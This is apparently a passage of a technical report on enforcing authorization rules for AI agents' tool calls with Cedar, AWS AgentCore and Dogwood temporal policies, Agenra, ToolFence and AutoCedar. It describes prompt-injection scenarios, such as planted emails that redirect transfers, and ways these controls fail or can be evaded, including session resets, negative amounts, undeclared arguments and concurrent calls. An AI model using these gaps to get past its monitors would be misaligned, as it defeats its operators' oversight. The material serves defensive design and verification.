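Cedar can't look up the order, so the retailer can fix the rule by having an interceptor replace the date the model supplied with the one in its order database. The AWS article that HKU SPACE reposted uses the same method to enforce a rule that users in the EU may not read individual insurance claims. The interceptor finds the user's location and adds it to the tool's arguments, and a Cedar policy then checks it.

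For refunds, the steps would be:

1. The model supplies an order number and an amount.
2. The interceptor looks up the order and checks that it belongs to the customer named in the login token.
3. It overwrites `order_day` with the date in the record. If it finds no matching order, it deletes the field.
4. The engine applies the 90-day rule.
5. The tool refunds the order with that number.

In the retailer's day numbering, today is 20,700 and the true order date is 20,500. If the model enters 20,690 as the order date, the interceptor changes it back to 20,500. The retailer's improved forbid requires a date of at least 20,610, so the engine denies the refund. It also denies the request if the date field is missing.

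The model still chooses the order number, but the number is now an instruction instead of a report. If the model gives the number of one of Ana's newer orders, the tool refunds that order.

The interceptor has to overwrite the date even when the model has supplied one. AgentCore builds its schema from the arguments that a tool declares, so a policy can test `order_day` only if the tool declares it. The model can then see the argument and fill it in. If an error handler forwarded the original call when the database was down, the engine would use the model's date.

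In the insurance example, the interceptor gives the location "UNKNOWN" to any user it can't find, but the policies forbid access only for "EU" and "RESTRICTED". A European user missing from the table could therefore read individual claims. Forbidding access unless the location is on an approved list would close this gap.

With this repair, the retailer relies on the interceptor's code and the order database instead of the model. This is a large improvement because neither takes instructions from a customer's message. But no Cedar proof covers the lookup, so the retailer has to test and monitor it separately. AWS logs policy decisions automatically, but developers have to add logging to an interceptor themselves. Another option is a temporal policy, which can require an argument to match a value that an earlier tool call returned.

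### Classifier scores inside a policy

Some rules depend on the meaning of text, which Cedar's operators can't judge. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced a way to use classifiers for such rules. Bedrock Guardrails can look for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls Guardrails an information provider, meaning it supplies a score when the engine evaluates a call.

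Suppose the refund tool has a text argument called `reason`. Following the syntax that Jinno used for violent content, the retailer could try to block prompt injection like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"store"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::PromptAttack(
    ["PROMPT_INJECTION"], [context.input.reason]
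  )["PROMPT_INJECTION"]
    .confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.4"))
};
```

AgentCore sends the reason to the classifier, receives a score from 0 to 1 and adds it to the data for the policy evaluation. The engine then compares the score with the threshold. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes the underlying service as "detect-only", so the customer decides what to do with each score.

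The policy's `confidenceScore` usually measures severity, meaning how strongly a text matches a category, rather than the model's confidence. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, scores for harmful content and prompt attacks measure severity, and only the score for sensitive information measures how certain the model is. A score of 0.8 for prompt injection therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of an attack. Severity scores come in steps of 0.2, so a threshold of "greater than 0.4" blocks texts that score 0.6 or more, and raising it to 0.5 would change nothing.

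The comparison with the threshold is deterministic, but the score itself is a statistical judgment and can vary. Jinno sent the same violent sentence in Japanese four times under the same configuration and policy, and AgentCore blocked it three times. Jinno thinks the score was fluctuating around the threshold. This informal test of one sentence shows that the same policy and text can lead to different decisions, but not how often this happens.

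A solver that treated the score as an unknown number could prove that the engine never allows a refund whose reason scores above 0.4, but an injected instruction might still score 0.4 or lower. The classifier also reads only the fields the policy names, so it would miss an instruction hidden in another argument.

Scores are safer in forbids than in permits. A forbid can only block requests, so the proof of the $500 limit holds however badly the classifier performs. If a permit instead allowed larger refunds whenever the score was low, a single misjudged text could let one through.

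AgentCore also handles errors in guardrail conditions differently from errors in ordinary Cedar conditions. When Jinno wrote one policy for two services with different providers, AgentCore couldn't find an attribute for one service and denied all of that service's requests, including harmless ones. If an ordinary forbid policy had a missing attribute, it would have produced an error and Cedar would have ignored the policy. Splitting the policy in two fixed the problem.

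AgentCore can also check a tool's output, for example to keep email addresses from reaching the agent. This check runs after the tool has finished, so it can hide the result of a refund from the agent but can't reverse the refund.

### From raw calls to typed fields

Before the engine can evaluate a tool call, some component has to translate it into a request with typed fields. On AgentCore this is mostly mechanical, since the schema comes from the tools. Redpanda's equivalent, the connector, also identifies the records and fields in a tool's response so policies can remove some of them. Millstone and colleagues count the connector among the parts of the system users have to trust.

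Suppose the refund tool has an optional argument, `bonus`, which it adds to the amount as compensation for a late delivery. If the translation leaves this argument out, no policy can test it. The validator finds no mistakes, and a solver proves that the engine never permits an amount of $500 or more. But if the model sends an amount of $450 and a bonus of $300, the tool pays $750.

The proof is still correct, because it covers requests made up of the fields in the schema, and in those the amount is always below 500. The gateway causes the problem by forwarding an argument that the engine never received. It can prevent this by rejecting any call with arguments that the schema doesn't declare. In Redpanda's design, if the connector leaves out a field that matters to a policy, the company has to deny calls that use that field or control them in another way.

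A proof applies to the real system only if the schema exactly matches the translation. Millstone and colleagues state this condition for using Cedar's analysis tool on their own policies. The mapping they released isn't a Cedar schema, and they didn't run the analysis on it.

A policy can also miss an entire tool. The insurance company's EU rule names the two tools that return individual claims. The server also offers `text_to_sql`, which the rule doesn't mention and the general permit allows. Judging by its name, this tool turns a question into a database query, so a European customer may be able to read individual claims through it. The database limits which rows each role can read, but the article doesn't say that it also limits them by location.

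Adding `text_to_sql` to the forbid would block it completely for European users. Allowing summaries while blocking individual claims would be much harder, because the tool's main input is presumably free text. A Cedar policy can search that text for a pattern, but it can't determine which records the resulting query will return. The database would have to enforce that rule.

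## Rules that depend on earlier calls

Even if every call reaches the engine and every field in the request is true, the retailer's agent can give Ana ten refunds of $400 each, because each one is below the $500 limit. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) makes the general point that a tool call can seem safe in isolation but be harmful because of the calls before it. AWS uses the term "temporal policies" for rules that take earlier calls into account.

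### Why a rule about one request isn't enough

Suppose the retailer wants to cap each customer's refunds at $1,000 a day, and the agent requests a $400 refund for Ana. The engine should deny the request if Ana has already received $900 that day and allow it if she has received nothing. But the request has the same arguments in both cases, and Cedar can't look up earlier requests. A Cedar policy can therefore enforce the cap only if the gateway supplies data that distinguishes the two cases.

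The same is true of prior approvals. If refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval, the refund request is identical whether or not the supervisor approved it. The agent could report the approval in an argument, but the policy would then depend on the model reporting it accurately. Similarly, if an agent must not send external messages after reading confidential data, the request to send an email doesn't show what the agent has read.

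A gateway could keep the running total and add it to each request, but an analysis of the policy wouldn't cover the code that does this.

These rules are valuable because they can limit the total damage an agent does. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, gives the example of an agent that may refund at most the original purchase price and only once per order. If the engine enforces both rules, the agent can never refund more than the total price of all orders, whatever instructions an attacker plants. An engine that evaluates each request on its own can enforce only the price limit.

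### How Dogwood works

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar, in August 2026, and AgentCore supports it. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds a clause that begins with `when temporal` and can refer to earlier events.

According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for a tool call. A `request` event records an authorized call and its arguments. A `response` event records a successful call and its output. An `error` event records that the engine denied the call or the tool failed.

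The retailer could write its rule about confidential data like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"read_customer_file"::request{
    eventResource: resource
  }
};
```

Once the agent has asked for a customer file, the engine denies its emails for the next 24 hours.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood is based on part of metric first-order temporal logic. A temporal logic describes how events follow one another. "Metric" means it can measure the time between events, and "first-order" means it has variables for the values inside them. A rule can therefore require that two events have the same account number, rather than only that some lookup took place.

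Number the events in a session 1 to n, where n is the current request, and let tᵢ be the time of event i. In the logic's usual notation, the two main operators have these meanings:

- **formerly within w P** is true if some event i ≤ n matches P and tₙ − tᵢ ≤ w.
- **A since within w P** is true if some event i ≤ n matches P, tₙ − tᵢ ≤ w, and A is true at every event after i, up to and including n.

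Dogwood can also count matching events or add up a value across them. AWS warns that an ordinary count doesn't distinguish between callers, so a rule that requires two approvals would accept two from the same person. InfoQ lists a separate operator for counting distinct values.

In these definitions i can equal n, so the history includes the current request. A rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the first would block every transfer if it checked the history for a transfer `request`, because each transfer would match its own event. AWS's version checks for a `response`, which the current transfer doesn't have yet.

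With error events, a rule can depend on earlier denials. For example, after the engine denies a refund, an agent might change the order date and try again. To block such retries, the retailer could forbid refunds for ten minutes after any refund error. Each denied retry would produce another error event, so the block would last until the agent had gone ten minutes without requesting a refund. A failure in the refund tool would also trigger the block, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

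The Cedar engine still makes the final decision. As InfoQ describes it, Dogwood turns each temporal condition into a field in the Cedar context. The email rule becomes something like this, where `read_file_recently` is an invented name:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when { context.read_file_recently };
```

When a request arrives, Dogwood's interpreter searches the event history, works out whether the condition is true and fills in the field. Cedar then evaluates the policy as usual.

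### Tying a transfer to an earlier lookup

Temporal rules can also check where an argument came from. AWS gives the example of a bank's agent that may transfer money only to an account it has already looked up. With shorter names and a different time limit, the rule is:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_funds",
  resource == Gateway::"bank"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"get_account_balance"::response{
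    eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

The last line of the condition compares a value that the lookup tool returned with one that the model wrote. Suppose the agent looks up a customer called Ben, and the tool returns account 71. The policy then allows transfers to account 71 for half an hour, but not to account 99, even if an email in the agent's inbox gives 99 as Ben's new account.

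The bank also needs a policy that permits the lookup. If the engine denies the lookup, AgentCore records an error instead of a response, and the transfer rule can never match.

This rule stops the agent from using an account number that it invented or copied from an email. It doesn't ensure that the account belongs to the right person, because the model chooses which customer to look up. An attacker who is also a customer of the bank could plant an instruction to look up the attacker's account and then transfer the money to it.

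The retailer can use the same method for order dates. Its refund permit could require an earlier `get_order` response whose order number and date equal those in the refund request. Both comparisons must be in the same event pattern, because otherwise the model could combine the number of an old order with the date of a recent one. This gives the same protection as an interceptor that overwrites the date, without custom code in the gateway.

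### Three transfers at once

Agents can issue several tool calls at the same time, which creates a problem for running totals. InfoQ describes AWS's example of three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a cap of $5,000. A rule for the cap could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_funds",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (s: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint).
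      where (formerly within 1h (
        Action::"transfer_funds"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: a
        } && tp(t)))) == s
    && s > 5000
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts of all transfer requests in the past hour, including the current one, and applies if the sum `s` is above 5,000. The variable `t` is an event's position in the history, which presumably keeps two transfers of the same amount from counting as one.

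If the author writes `response` instead of `request`, the sum includes only completed transfers. None of the three has finished when the engine makes its decisions:

| Transfer | Sum of requests | Decision | Sum of responses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | allow | 0 | allow |
| Second | 4,000 | allow | 0 | allow |
| Third | 6,000 | deny | 0 | allow |

The version that counts requests lets out $4,000, and the version that counts responses lets out $6,000. Adding the current transfer's amount to the sum of responses would make the second version work for transfers made one after another. That change wouldn't help here, because each of the three sums would be only $2,000.

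Counting requests has a disadvantage too. If the bank's system rejects a transfer after the engine has allowed it, the amount still counts towards the cap although no money has moved. Overcounting is safer than undercounting when the cap is meant to limit losses.

The same problem seems to affect another AWS example, in which an approval is good for only one transfer. The rule permits a transfer if an approval came within the past hour and no transfer has completed since. Two simultaneous transfers after one approval would both be permitted, because neither has completed yet. AWS tells users to wait until the approval's response is in the history before they request the transfer, but that doesn't prevent the second transfer. Counting transfer requests instead of completed transfers would prevent it, but a failed transfer would then use up the approval.

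### Sessions and the event history

AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a condition covers only events from the current session. The caller chooses the session identifier and sends it with every request. If the engine has any temporal policies, a request without an identifier fails. But a new identifier starts with an empty history, so all counts and totals return to zero. AWS therefore warns that such a rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

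How much this matters depends on who controls the identifier. If the retailer's orchestrator sets it in ordinary code, a model that only writes tool calls cannot change it, but an agent that can run its own programs and use the gateway's credentials might be able to. If the retailer starts a new session for each chat, Ana could also get around the daily refund cap by closing one chat and opening another. The retailer could prevent this by building the identifier from the customer's account number and the date, so that all of Ana's chats on one day share a history.

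Time windows can't exceed 24 hours. If an agent read a confidential file two days ago and saved notes about it, the email rule no longer applies, though the notes may still contain the data. AWS also limits each engine to 25 temporal policies, with at most three temporal operators in each.

When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends all of the engine's active temporal sessions, because their histories no longer match the current rules. Agents then have to start new sessions with empty histories. Editing a rule about emails would therefore also reset every refund total, and an agent that had just read a customer file could send emails again.

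AgentCore's temporal policies also don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in different AWS accounts or regions. Every event pattern must refer to the same resource as the current request, and in AWS's examples that resource is the gateway. So if the retailer put its customer files behind one gateway and its email tool behind another, the email rule apparently couldn't depend on earlier calls to the files.

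Companies that run Dogwood themselves have more to secure. According to InfoQ, AWS intends the reference interpreter for testing, not production, and the project's documentation calls for trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage of the history. A missing event could make a total too low or hide that an agent has read a file.

AWS has since extended the approach to actions on a computer, many of which never pass through a gateway. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that AWS built on Dogwood. The sandbox checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands or code.

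### What a solver could still prove

Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of adding the conditions to Cedar.

Some analysis should still be possible, though this is an inference from Dogwood's design and not a documented feature. After the translation, a temporal condition is a true-or-false field in the Cedar context, so a solver could treat it as unknown, as it does the amount of a refund.

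Suppose the solver finds no combination of request, stored data and temporal field value that the policies allow but the company's ceiling excludes. Every possible history makes the temporal field either true or false, and the solver has covered both values. The policies therefore stay under the ceiling whatever the agent did earlier.

For example, the bank could check that its policies never permit a transfer unless the lookup condition is true. The lookup rule is a permit, so if a colleague later adds a broader permit that also covers transfers, the engine will allow transfers without a lookup. The solver would then report a counterexample in which the field is false and the broader permit applies.

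Other counterexamples might be impossible in practice. Suppose one field records whether an approval came within the past hour, and another records whether one came within the past 24 hours. If the first is true, the second must be too. A solver that treats the fields as unrelated could report a violation in which the first is true and the second is false, which no history can produce. The policy author could remove this false alarm by adding the relationship as an assumption.

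Guarantees of access would become harder to prove. The retailer may want to show that customers can always get refunds below $20. If a temporal rule blocks a customer's refunds after three in a day, the solver can set that rule's field to true and report a violation. This violation is real because the customer's fourth refund that day would fail.

This method can show that the engine denies a transfer whenever the field for "total above 5,000" is true, but it can't prove that the agent never transfers more than $5,000 in an hour, because the solver has no information about what the field means. Proving that cap requires an argument about sequences of requests. Each transfer that the engine allows leaves the sum of requests at or below 5,000, and as time passes, old amounts only drop out of the sum. The cap therefore holds throughout a session, as long as AgentCore records each request before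 it decides the next one and no amount is negative.

A cap on total transfers can fail if amounts can be negative, which is easy to miss. AWS's sample rule for a transfer budget adds up an integer argument without checking its sign, so a request to transfer minus $10,000 lowers the total by $10,000. The bank's system will probably reject that transfer, but the request stays in the history, and under a $5,000 cap the agent could then transfer $15,000. An ordinary Cedar policy that forbids amounts of zero or less prevents this, and a solver can confirm that no other policy allows such amounts.

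### Agenra and permissions that calls use up

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a different language for rules about sequences, with more of its behavior proved in Lean. An Agenra policy contains an ordered list of permissions, each of which can be used a certain number of times. When the agent makes a call, the monitor counts it against the first matching permission in the list that has uses left.

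The monitor's core is compiled Lean code, whereas Cedar's production engine is written in Rust. In the paper's tests, complete workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds with an equivalent Python core.

The paper's main subject is what happens when someone edits such a list. Consider a task in which an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either object:

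| Calls | Original permissions | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | allow, allow | allow, deny |
| Delete B, then A | allow, allow | allow, allow |
| Delete A, then A again | allow, deny | allow, allow |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission. Only the second is left, and it doesn't cover B, so a legitimate workflow fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which the task was meant to rule out.

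In Dogwood, widening a permit can remove access, which never happens in plain Cedar. For example, if a bank permits a new type of transfer, transfers of that type may use up the hourly cap and block a later transfer that the old policies would have allowed. Comparing the old and new policies one request at a time wouldn't reveal this.

A better method of choosing which permission to use up doesn't solve the problem in general, because the right choice can depend on calls the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose one permission covers a single use of A or B, another covers a single use of A or C, and the agent calls A first. If the monitor counts that call against the first permission, a later call to B fails, and if it counts the call against the second, a later call to C fails.

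Agenra instead checks whether each edit preserves existing workflows. A Python program proposes a relation between the old and new counts of used permissions. Lean then checks that whenever the old permissions can cover a call, the new ones can too, and that the counts still satisfy the relation afterwards. If this holds for every call from every related pair of counts, it holds for call sequences of any length. In the example with A and B, the check fails at the second step because, after the deletion of A, the old list can still cover B but the new one can't.

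Shivakumar and colleagues tested the method on 51 policy revisions. These included all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions, and edits to resources, arguments and limits. A separate program that explored every possible sequence found that 21 revisions preserved the existing workflows and 30 didn't. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. The researchers wrote the revisions themselves and don't present them as typical of real edits. They also certified one change from a real application, which raised an agent's quota of free messages from five to ten. Their model simplified that application, which refunds the quota when a message fails.

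A policy change can preserve every existing workflow and still be unsafe. In another test, an agent may send a report to one person, once. Raising that limit to two preserves the existing workflows but also allows a second approved message. Agenra can look for such violations by searching all sequences up to a chosen length, but the search quickly slows as that length grows. A search of up to six events took less than a second, and one of up to eight took more than two and a half minutes.

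The proofs assume that the monitor processes one call at a time, so they don't cover simultaneous transfers like those in AWS's example. Agenra enforces this assumption with a lock that holds each call until the previous one finishes. The proofs about revisions also assume that tools return the same results under the old and new policies. Users have to trust the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean, as well as the declarations of what each tool does.

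There is less evidence that Agenra blocks attacks better than simpler defenses. In one set of trials, fixed attacks caused an unprotected agent to send a confidential report in 15 of 20 cases. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a guard the researchers wrote by hand for the task. Agenra's advantage is that it can check a later change to the rules.

### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that writes its own rules for each task. A language model converts the user's request into a list of permitted tools, with limits on their arguments, order and number of uses. This model reads the request and trusted tool descriptions, but none of the material that an attacker might control. A monitor without a language model then checks each call. It reserves one use of a permission before the tool runs, so two simultaneous calls can't both use the last one, and it restores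 that use if it can confirm that nothing happened. When the agent needs a permission that the list lacks, a second language model decides whether to grant it. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 0%. On a benchmark of attacks spread over many steps, the rate fell only from 76.3% to 29.4%. An attacker can make a harmful step look necessary to the task, and the second model may then approve permissions that are too broad. Since language models write and extend the rules during each task, a company can't check the complete set with a solver before the agent starts work.

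## Whether the policy says what its author meant

Even if a rule is enforced on every call, with accurate attributes and a complete history, it will allow or block the wrong calls if its author wrote the wrong rule. Companies usually keep their rules in prose, which someone has to translate into policies. Vendors now offer language models to do the translation, which saves time but can leave a company with policies that nobody on its staff wrote.

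### Three questions about a policy

The validator checks whether the policy is well formed by comparing it with the schema. A solver checks whether the policy meets a stated target, such as the finance department's rule that no agent may refund $1,000 or more. Neither tool can check whether the target is right, because both compare one formal text with another, and what the department wanted exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head.

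Suppose the department meant that no customer should get $1,000 or more back on one order, but the ceiling limits each refund separately. The validator accepts the retailer's policies, the solver proves that they stay under the ceiling, and the agent can still pay Ana $1,200 for a single order in three refunds of $400.

### AgentCore's authoring loop

In AgentCore, an administrator can describe in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. AWS explains how the service turns the description into Cedar:

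1. A language model drafts the policies.
2. AgentCore generates a schema from the tool descriptions, and the validator checks the draft against it.
3. Cedar Analysis translates each policy into a formula and looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
4. If either check fails, the errors guide a correction.

The validator catches a draft that tests `context.input.total` when the tool's argument is `amount`. The analysis catches contradictions and rules that allow every request, as in AWS's faulty refund and discount policies. AWS writes that the loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

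The analysis checks the draft against a very general requirement, that the policy should allow some requests and deny others. Nearly every policy meets this requirement, whether it is sensible or mistaken.

The quality of the description therefore matters a lot. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises authors to replace "when the amount is reasonable" with a figure, and to add brackets to "A or B and C". It also lists as a mistake a sentence that lets users with the permission `admin:write` update insurance coverage without requiring the insurance policy to be active. But that sentence is precise, and only its author knows whether a condition is missing.

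AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer version that also writes temporal rules. It first splits the document into single rules and sets aside those Dogwood can't express. For example, Dogwood can't ban wire transfers at weekends because it can't test the day of the week. This is a useful precaution, since a model translating such rules might produce a policy that passes validation but enforces a different rule.

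The remaining sentences can be ambiguous. In AWS's example, a bank blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in 12 hours would exceed $50,000. "Transferred" could include failed attempts or only completed transfers. The model interpreted the total as the sum of all transfer requests, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap.

It is also unclear what that choice means, because AWS writes here that denied calls count as attempts, but its guide to temporal policies describes a request event as recording an authorized call. If denied calls count, an agent that once asks to transfer $60,000 can't transfer anything for the next 12 hours.

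AWS notes that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant", and it returns each Dogwood policy next to its source sentence so that a person can compare them. In its programming documentation for *start_policy_generation*, AWS also tells users to test generated policies in log-only mode before production.

### A wrong policy that passes every check

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of a mistake that's hard to spot. A company's finance managers may pay invoices only in business hours, and the invoices must be approved unless the manager is on the corporate network. An obvious way to write this in Cedar, with invented names, is:

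```
permit (
  principal in Role::"finance_manager",
  action == Action::"issue_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.business_hours && resource.approved };

permit (
  principal in Role::"finance_manager",
  action == Action::"issue_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.corporate_network };
```

Given a matching schema, both policies are valid. Each allows some requests and denies others, and they don't conflict. However, the second lets a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight. Let B mean business hours, A an approved invoice and N the corporate network:

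meant = B ∧ (A ∨ N)

written = (B ∧ A) ∨ N

written ∧ ¬meant = N ∧ ¬B

A solver would find the midnight payment immediately if someone had written the intended rule as a ceiling, but without one it has nothing to compare the policies with. A careless reader could also take the original sentence to mean that the network exception lifts both restrictions. The solver can show that the two readings differ, but someone in the finance department has to choose between them. It is probably easier to ask that person whether a manager in the office may pay an invoice at midnight than to ask them to review the Cedar code.

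Such mistakes seem to be common when a model writes the policy in one attempt. Zhou and colleagues tested models on 375 made-up scenarios, each with a hidden set of checks on what the policy must and must not allow. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 98% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5 in all of them, but their policies passed every check in only 34% and 31% of scenarios, respectively. Both models' policies passed roughly 70% of the individual checks, so many of the failed policies were partly right.

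Feedback helps more when it is specific. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on verified examples, it passed every check in 43% of scenarios. Telling it only that its policy had failed and letting it try again added 2 percentage points. Showing it the failed checks and counterexamples raised its success rate to 64%.

These figures depend on the hidden checks being right. An automated pipeline wrote the checks, and the researchers acknowledge that symbolic checking can't establish whether they match the requirements. People and language models reviewed only a sample. Some failures may therefore come from different readings of an ambiguous sentence.

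A policy can match the sentence it was translated from and still miss what the author meant, because the sentence left something out. The bank in AWS's example requires a supervisor's approval for a refund of more than $500, and the generated policy checks that the approval was for the same charge. But the approval tool receives only the charge number, not an amount. A supervisor could approve a refund for a $600 charge, and the agent could then refund $2,500 for it. The policy would allow this, so the bank would have to rely on the refund tool to compare the amounts.

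### Agreeing on the target first

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds a target specific to the document before it writes a policy. A language model breaks the requirements into small statements called atoms. A reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves or rejects each atom, and the system calculates the target from the approved ones.

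Their main example is a web app through which a musician shares a new album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is released. The app denies everything else.

The system starts with the schema, which determines what any later statement can express. A model could record band membership in two ways:

```
principal.role == "band member"

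resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

The first stores each user's role as text, so a drummer in any band can download the album. The second links the track to its album, the album to its band and the band to its members, so only members of that band can download the album.

No later check can detect that the first version is wrong, so someone has to notice the problem while reviewing the schema. Under that schema, requests don't include the user's band, so the target has to use the role text too. Both the policy and the target would then admit members of any band, and the solver would find that they agree.

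In the researchers' test run, with Claude Haiku 5.5 writing the atoms and a model reviewing them, the system chose the second version. But the same run let a similar mistake through. The approved condition for the producer was `principal.isProducer`, which is true of a user who produced any album, so if the app hosts several albums, another band's producer can download this one. The paper later uses this condition to demonstrate corrections. A reviewer decides that the sentence covers only this album's producer, and the system rewrites that atom, adds a `producer` attribute to albums and leaves the other approvals in place.

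Next, the system works out how the sentences combine. "The producer may also download any track" adds a second way to get access, while the embargo restricts all access. Vatsa and colleagues represent this as a map in which a request must satisfy all the restrictions on an action and all the conditions of at least one way to get access.

The system then calculates floors and ceilings. A ceiling, as before, limits what the policy may allow, and a floor is a set of requests that it must allow. For downloads, the target is:

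- **Band floor:** the user belongs to the album's band, and the track isn't under embargo.
- **Producer floor:** the user is a producer, and the track isn't under embargo.
- **Ceiling:** the request is in one of the two floors.

If L is all the requests in the floors and U is all the requests under the ceiling, the policy meets the target when

L ⊆ permitted requests ⊆ U

Here L and U are equal because the document states that everything else is denied, so the policy must allow exactly those downloads. If a document doesn't state whether its list is complete, the system asks the reviewer. If the list is incomplete, U can be larger than L, and the model may allow or deny the requests in between.

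The target covers only actions that the document allows or restricts, though. If the app also had a tool for deleting tracks and the final policy mistakenly permitted it, no check would fail, even though the document denies everything it doesn't describe. This could matter for agents, because a schema generated from an MCP server includes every tool on the server.

### Repairing the policy from counterexamples

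Once the target is fixed, the model writes a policy and the solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. The solver also checks that the policy can't produce an error on the requests it covers, which rules out problems like the overflow that disabled the retailer's 90-day rule.

To show how a repair works, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy. The solver returned a counterexample in which the producer, who isn't in the band, downloads a track under embargo. The system then sends the model the ceiling and the counterexample, with a message that the policy is too permissive. If a policy misses a floor, the system instead sends an instruction to loosen it. The model can change the policy but not the target. By default, the system returns no policy after 20 failed attempts.

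When the system has calculated the target itself, this step is easier than it looks, and the difficult part is getting the target right. Each floor is already a Cedar permit, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that the floors combined always meet such a target.

### What AutoCedar's results measure

The researchers tested the system in three ways:

| Test | Source of the target | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
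|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 221 tasks | Supplied with each task | 221 met the target | not comparable |
| 200 cases with reference policies | AutoCedar | 178 equivalent to the reference | 132 equivalent |
| 316 requests from requirements documents | AutoCedar | 268 decided correctly | 109 decided correctly |

The perfect score in the first row concerns only the second of the three questions, because the benchmark supplied the schema and the target. It shows that the repair loop works. GPT-5.5 needed 1.7 attempts per task on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 2.5, at less than five cents a task. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 met 85 targets in one attempt without seeing them, 94 with the ordinary messages from Cedar's tools, and all 100 with AutoCedar's repair instructions.

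The second test is better evidence of whether a policy matches what its author meant. For each case, a program generated a reference policy and a structured description, and a language model rewrote the description as prose. AutoCedar and direct generation used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and the same schema. A solver then checked whether each resulting policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference.

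AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies met their targets. Nineteen of them differed from the reference policy because the target was wrong. In 16 cases the floor included requests that the reference denies, in two the ceiling excluded requests that the reference allows, and in one case both happened. The reference policy would have failed AutoCedar's checks in all 19 cases.

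In the album example, suppose the reviewer mistakenly approves a map in which the embargo applies only to band members. The producer's floor then includes tracks under embargo. If the model writes the correct policy, the solver reports that the policy denies a request the floor requires it to allow, and the system prompts the model to loosen the policy. A wrong target can therefore cause the repair loop to replace a correct policy with an incorrect one. Seventeen of the 19 errors were of this more dangerous type, where the target required too much access.

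The third test used requirements for a course registration system, conference software and a medical records system, and each method had to write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the 316 requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The schemas from direct generation could express 253, but its policies decided only 109 correctly.

Most of that gap comes from the medical records system. There, direct generation used broad actions and generic resources, which made many requests expressible but lost the distinctions the rules needed. It decided only 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly, compared with 58 of 64 across the other two systems.

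Real documents are probably harder than the 200 reference cases, whose prose the researchers describe as more explicit than usual. It is also unclear how well people would review atoms. In a small study, 14 readers preferred AutoCedar's policies in 82 of 98 answers, but they compared finished policies rather than approving atoms. A tired reviewer who approves a hundred atoms in a row might miss the same mistakes as one who skims the final policy.

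### Which requirements can become rules

Before a company can check whether a policy matches a requirement, a rule must be able to enforce that requirement. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) looked for such requirements in 80 benchmarks for AI agent security and safety. Of these, 61% gave the agent no explicit safety requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

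The researchers then examined three detailed policies, for an airline's booking agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. After leaving out sentences that weren't requirements on the agent, they judged that symbolic rules could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the booking agent, 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical records agent, or 93 of 126 (74%) overall.

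A Cedar policy couldn't enforce all of these requirements, because the researchers counted any check that ordinary program code can make, including fixed reply templates and confirmation prompts. By their percentages, validating a tool call before it runs was enough for about 61 of the 126 requirements, or just under half. Only five needed temporal rules or tracking of where data goes.

The requirements that the researchers couldn't enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common-sense judgments. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. The researchers suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, but it differs from the airline's rule because a customer who writes "I want my money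 back for the delay" would get nothing.

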